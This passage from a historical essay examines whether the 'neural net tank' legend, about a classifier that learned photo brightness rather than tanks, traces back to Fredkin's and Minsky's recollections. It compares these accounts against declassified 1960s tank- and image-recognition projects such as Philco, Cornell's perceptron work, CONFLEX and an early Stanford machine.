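There is no direct evidence for the fourth step, in which a suggestion was retold as an actual failure. The step is still plausible, because Dreyfus dropped the word "legend" between two texts in a single year, and someone could drop a "may have" just as easily. But the earliest hint of a circulating story is Chris Brew's memory of hearing a version with pigeons in 1984, so the remark can't be traced for about twenty years.

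The fifth step offers a reason why Kanal didn't deny the rumour, but the simplest explanation is that he hadn't heard it or didn't recognise his own project in it. Although the Army classified the final reports, Kanal and Randall described good results in public in August 1964, and they returned to the same problem with Harley in 1968. Kanal also published broad surveys of pattern recognition in 1972 and 1974. He could have denied the rumour in any of these places without revealing a classified figure. Gwern adds that the two men were reassigned to an entirely different task after the Army's decision, whereas in the quoted foreword Kanal says only that the money went to another group.

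The third step could also have gone differently. In Minsky's version, the researchers discover within a few hours that one set of pictures is darker, which is about how long a speaker who had just heard a remark like Fredkin's would need to go back and compare the photographs. If so, Fredkin was right, the speaker found out the same day, and the failure in the story really happened. The only evidence for this version is the match between the two recollections, but there is no more evidence for Gwern's version, in which the matter was left open.

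### How far the story shaped the memories

The story had been in print for almost twenty years when Minsky spoke and for longer when Fredkin wrote. Fredkin knew it, since he begins with it and then explains where it came from. People who recall an event after hearing a story about it can easily take details from the story, so the details that match are the least useful as evidence. Fredkin and the Dreyfus brothers both describe one place photographed twice, with the tanks in sunshine. Fredkin could have taken these details from their version, or his remark could have reached the brothers. He did not simply repeat Yudkowsky's published version, in which the tanks are under cloud.

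Fredkin's departures from the popular story are better evidence. His account has no second set of photographs and no returned machine, and nobody proves the network wrong. If he had based the memory on the popular story, he would probably have kept the ending, which would have vindicated him. "Random net" is also a period expression that the printed versions don't use, so it looks like a real memory, although it is the detail that fits Kanal and Randall worst.

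The forest, camouflage and perfect score in Minsky's version are standard parts of the tale, but the two rolls of film seem to be his own. Like Fredkin, and like Fernando Pereira in his 1994 version, Minsky says the network had learned overall brightness. The three accounts may share a source, and Fredkin's remark is a good candidate. If so, Minsky was retelling Fredkin's anecdote without the doubt, and his video adds no independent support.

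Minsky and Fredkin had plenty of opportunity to exchange stories at MIT, where Minsky taught from 1958 and Fredkin joined the faculty in 1968. Hubert Dreyfus taught there too, from 1960 until he left for Berkeley in 1968. Fredkin's remark may therefore have reached Dreyfus through MIT, but probably not directly. Dreyfus's 1972 book attacking AI doesn't include the tank story, though it would have suited his argument very well, so he probably hadn't heard it by then.

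A commenter on *Detecting Tanks* wrote that a PhD supervisor had told the story as if from "more direct knowledge". Someone asked for the place and date but got no answer.

Kanal's memory is the least likely of the three to have been shaped by the tale. His foreword came out in 1991, the year of the tale's first known broadcast, and he discusses tanks, photographs and neural networks together without any sign of having heard it. He also doesn't mention anyone standing up at a talk to say that the pictures differed in brightness. If Fredkin did say that to him, Kanal had forgotten it by then or didn't think it worth including.

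## Other tank-recognition projects of the 1960s

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* rejects the possibility that the US military paid for many learning machines that looked for tanks, any of which Fredkin could have heard about in a talk. Gwern argues that other projects would have left reports, which the government would have declassified by now, and that early neural-network researchers don't seem to have worked much on tanks. Jürgen Schmidhuber's history of the field never mentions tanks, and Gwern's searches mostly turned up papers about tanks for mixing chemicals. On this view, Philco's detector is the natural candidate because it has hardly any rivals.

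Kanal and Randall's project had rivals, some of whose papers are public. The CIA released two relevant files in 2005, and the Stanford Research Institute has put early reports online. A search for "neural network" and "tank" could easily miss them, because engineers in the 1960s used terms like "imagery screening", "learning machines" and "prenormalization".

### A learning machine tested on tanks

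Prenormalization means removing differences unrelated to what an object is, such as its position and angle, before a classifier receives the picture. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966) is a contractor's final report on two ways of doing this for aerial photographs. The engineers swept a narrow slit across each picture at many angles and measured the light that came through, which gave them a wave. Moving an object within the frame changes when its part of the wave arrives but not the shape of that part, and turning the object changes only the order of the parts. So the engineers ignored the timing and counted how often the wave resembled each of ten reference curves.

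They turned each count into 100 values of +1 or −1, making 1,000 inputs. A computer program then acted as a threshold logic unit, adding up the weighted inputs and classifying the picture by the sign of the total. The weights began at zero. Whenever the classification was wrong, or the total was too close to zero, the program moved each weight one step up or down, continuing until it classified every training picture correctly. This training makes the program much more like a perceptron than Philco's detector was. The program was a substitute for CONFLEX I, a purpose-built learning machine whose disc memory had failed.

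In one experiment the engineers trained the program to tell tanks from a background of natural terrain and other man-made objects, then tested it on new pictures. It identified 88.9% of the tanks and 61.4% of the backgrounds, which they combined into an overall score of 84.3%. The overall score overstates the program's ability. For the three percentages to agree, about 83% of the test pictures must have been tanks, so a machine that always answered "tank" would have scored about 83%. The average of the two rates, 75%, is a fairer measure, and it is better than chance but far below the perfect scores in the tank story.

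A further test checked whether rotating the picture mattered. The program recognised 178 of 206 tank images, probably about 50 pictures scanned four times, with similar results at each of four angles. The test included no backgrounds, so it can't show whether the program was responding to the tanks or to something else about the photographs.

The engineers never specified whether they meant army tanks or oil tanks, which were also common targets in aerial photography. They probably meant army tanks, because a rotation test would be nearly pointless for a round oil tank.

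The engineers recorded no control for lighting or film in the tank experiments. When they tested the scanner on geometric shapes, they gave every shape the same area so that each let through the same amount of light, but they did nothing similar for the photographs. The Air Force and the Army supplied the pictures, and the engineers sorted them only by content, because grading their quality was "far beyond the scope of the program". Some of the target pictures also had opaque edges and other marks. If these marks were more common on tank pictures than on backgrounds, the system could have learned to use them, and the test would not have revealed it.

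The engineers compared the wave with the reference curves using an adapted form of statistical correlation, which gave some protection against differences in brightness. Standard correlation subtracts the average and divides by the spread, so replacing every value *x* with *ax* + *b*, where *a* is positive, doesn't change the result. If their version kept both steps, uniformly increasing a picture's brightness or contrast would not have changed the counts. Shadows and film edges would still have affected them.

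The engineers suspected "over-training", because they had made the program fit even very poor examples of each class, but they did not report that lighting had misled it. They also complained that each company tested its device on photographs that suited it, "since good results promote any program". To fix this, they proposed a shared library of film with many examples of each target in different seasons, surroundings and film qualities. Such a library would have been a good defence against dataset bias, and the proposal shows that people in the field were worrying about their photographs by 1966.

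### Who built CONFLEX

The CIA removed the contractor's name from the 1966 report. The most likely candidate is Scope Incorporated of Falls Church, Virginia. Scope owned the patent *Time Domain Prenormalizer* (Uffelman and Holford, 1971), which describes the same combination as the report of a rotating line scan, a set of filters and an output that doesn't depend on the object's position or angle. Malcolm Uffelman also published a 1968 paper called "Target detection, prenormalization, and learning machines", whose title covers the whole subject of the study. The match is close, but it doesn't prove that Scope did the experiments.

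An earlier memo, *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963), connects the scanning method to CONFLEX. In it, an official describes two briefings that March, one about each machine. CONFLEX, short for "conditioned reflex computer", had grown out of an Air Force study contract in late 1960, and its builders had finished the prototype in November 1962. They had shown it learning to identify pictures of people, and they were already using a slit scanner to prepare photographs. The official thought so much work was going on in the field that his staff needed more information before they could plan a programme of their own. This is hard to reconcile with Gwern's impression that almost nobody was working in the field.

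### The perceptron and aerial photographs

The CIA also removed the name of the organisation behind the perceptron briefing, but reprints attached to the memo still show that it was the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, where Rosenblatt had developed the perceptron. One of its researchers, A. E. Murray, had published an article on perceptrons and photo interpretation in 1961. By 1963 the laboratory was working mainly on how to prepare photographs for a perceptron, and the Navy was about to stop paying for the project.

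An attached paper explains the method. A computer compared the brightness *A* of each point with the points in a square frame around it. If *m* is the average brightness of the frame and *σ* its standard deviation, the point counted as part of an object when

|*A* − *m*| ≥ max(1, 2*σ*).

Brightening the whole picture by a fixed amount raises *A* and *m* equally and does not change *σ*, so the same points pass. The computer then cut out each object as a silhouette, centred it, turned it upright and enlarged it to a standard size. The silhouette would then go to a trained classifier, possibly a simple perceptron, which fits Fredkin's phrase "random net" much better than Philco's system does.

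The laboratory presented recognition results in Washington in December 1962. Its classifier correctly identified 59 of 60 "tanks" and 444 of 450 objects overall, and wrongly accepted 8 of 270 other shapes. The images were artificial silhouettes without sky or sunshine, so the classifier couldn't have learned the weather from them. The "tanks" may not have been army tanks, because the attached paper lists "tanks" among its simple objects and, a few lines later, gives "storage tanks" as an example of the same group.

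### The Stanford machine

The Army laboratory at Fort Monmouth that sponsored Philco's study also paid the Stanford Research Institute to investigate pattern recognition. Brain, Childress and colleagues (1960) reported in *Graphical Data Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation* that by the middle of that year they were building a small perceptron-type machine. It had a grid of 8 by 8 photocells and 65 adjustable memory units, each connected at random to about ten photocells. The mechanical construction was 40% complete, so nobody had trained it yet. The tanks in the report are oil tanks, which the researchers wanted to find on aerial photographs along with features such as road junctions.

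The design could have suffered from the fault in Minsky's story. A memory unit became active when the light from its photocells passed a set level, so a brighter picture would have activated more units. However, Brain and colleagues planned to remove the grey tones first. They laid a photographic negative over a matching positive so that the tones cancelled out, then shone light through at an angle so that only the outlines of objects appeared. The cancellation required development about as exact as for colour film, so two rolls "developed differently", as Minsky put it, could have left traces of grey. There is no report of this happening.

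The institute continued to work in this area. In *Calculus of Networks of Adaptive Elements*, Duda and Nilsson (1965) told the Air Force that there had been particular progress in building and applying learning machines over the previous four years. Their description is consistent with a later experiment on army tanks, perhaps within the MINOS project that Minsky may have had in mind, but it isn't evidence of one.

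### How well the projects match

| Account or project | Trained network | Tanks | Photographs | Place | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fredkin's memory | Yes, a random net | Army tanks | The same field with and without tanks | Talk in Los Angeles | About 1963 |
| Minsky's story | Yes, a perceptron | Camouflaged army tanks | Forest scenes on two rolls of film | An American research institution | Not given |
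| Philco | Layered, with calculated weights | Army tanks | Aerial | Talk in Los Angeles | 1962–1964 |
| Cornell | Yes, perceptron research | Possibly storage tanks | Artificial silhouettes in the recognition test | Buffalo; results presented in Washington | 1962 |
| CONFLEX study | Yes, simulated on a computer | Probably army tanks | Aerial | Probably Falls Church | Report of 1966 |
| Stanford machine | Not yet trained | Oil tanks | Aerial | Northern California | 1960 |

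No project matches every point of Fredkin's account or Minsky's. Philco's project best matches the place and subject in Fredkin's account, Cornell's best matches the random net he described, and the CONFLEX study best matches the trained military machine in Minsky's account. The CONFLEX report came out 47 years before Fredkin's email, so it fits his "about half a century" almost as well as Philco's talk does.

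The Los Angeles location is weaker evidence than it seems for tying the legend to Kanal and Randall, since Cornell engineers spoke there in the same session. The session's organiser, J. K. Hawkins, had worked nearby on a similar problem. In *Automatic Photo Reading*, Hawkins and Munsey used layers of high-contrast film to detect parked and moving cars in an aerial photograph. They designed every step by hand, so there was no network that could have learned the wrong feature, but their work shows that Philco's engineers were not the only people in the area who had built a vehicle detector. Gwern also wonders whether Fredkin's meeting was at Caltech or the RAND Corporation. A seminar at either could have included a visitor from any of these projects.

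Gwern identifies the research behind Fredkin's question as Kanal and Randall's partly by assuming that few others were doing anything similar. That assumption is wrong, and the other candidates weaken the identification. Fredkin may still have asked about real tank research, and the story may still have grown from his question.

### What the silence can prove

None of these documents describes a classifier misled by brightness. How much this counts against the story depends on how likely a real failure was to leave a record that someone would have found. If a person starts out thinking a failure was as likely as not, and a real one had a 90% chance of leaving such a record, finding none lowers the probability of a failure from 50% to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. If the chance was 20%, the probability falls only to 0.8/1.8, or about 44%.

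The 1966 report suggests that a contractor who knew about a failure would be fairly likely to record it. These engineers described their failures to a sponsor whose funding they still wanted, even though Minsky complained that researchers rarely publish failures. They reported the broken machine, the over-training, and a test in which their classifier recognised only 16.7% of runways, mislabelling most runways as orchards. If the Pentagon had tested a finished system and sent it back, as one version of the tank story says, that should have left even more records, so the lack of any is fairly good evidence against that version.

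It is much weaker evidence against what Fredkin and Minsky described. Researchers who discovered within a few hours that one roll of film was darker could have taken new pictures and would have had little reason to mention the problem in a final report. A remark from the audience would leave no record unless someone transcribed the discussion. Philco's classified final reports are still missing from the public record. If anyone answered Fredkin's objection in writing, those reports are the most likely place to find the answer.
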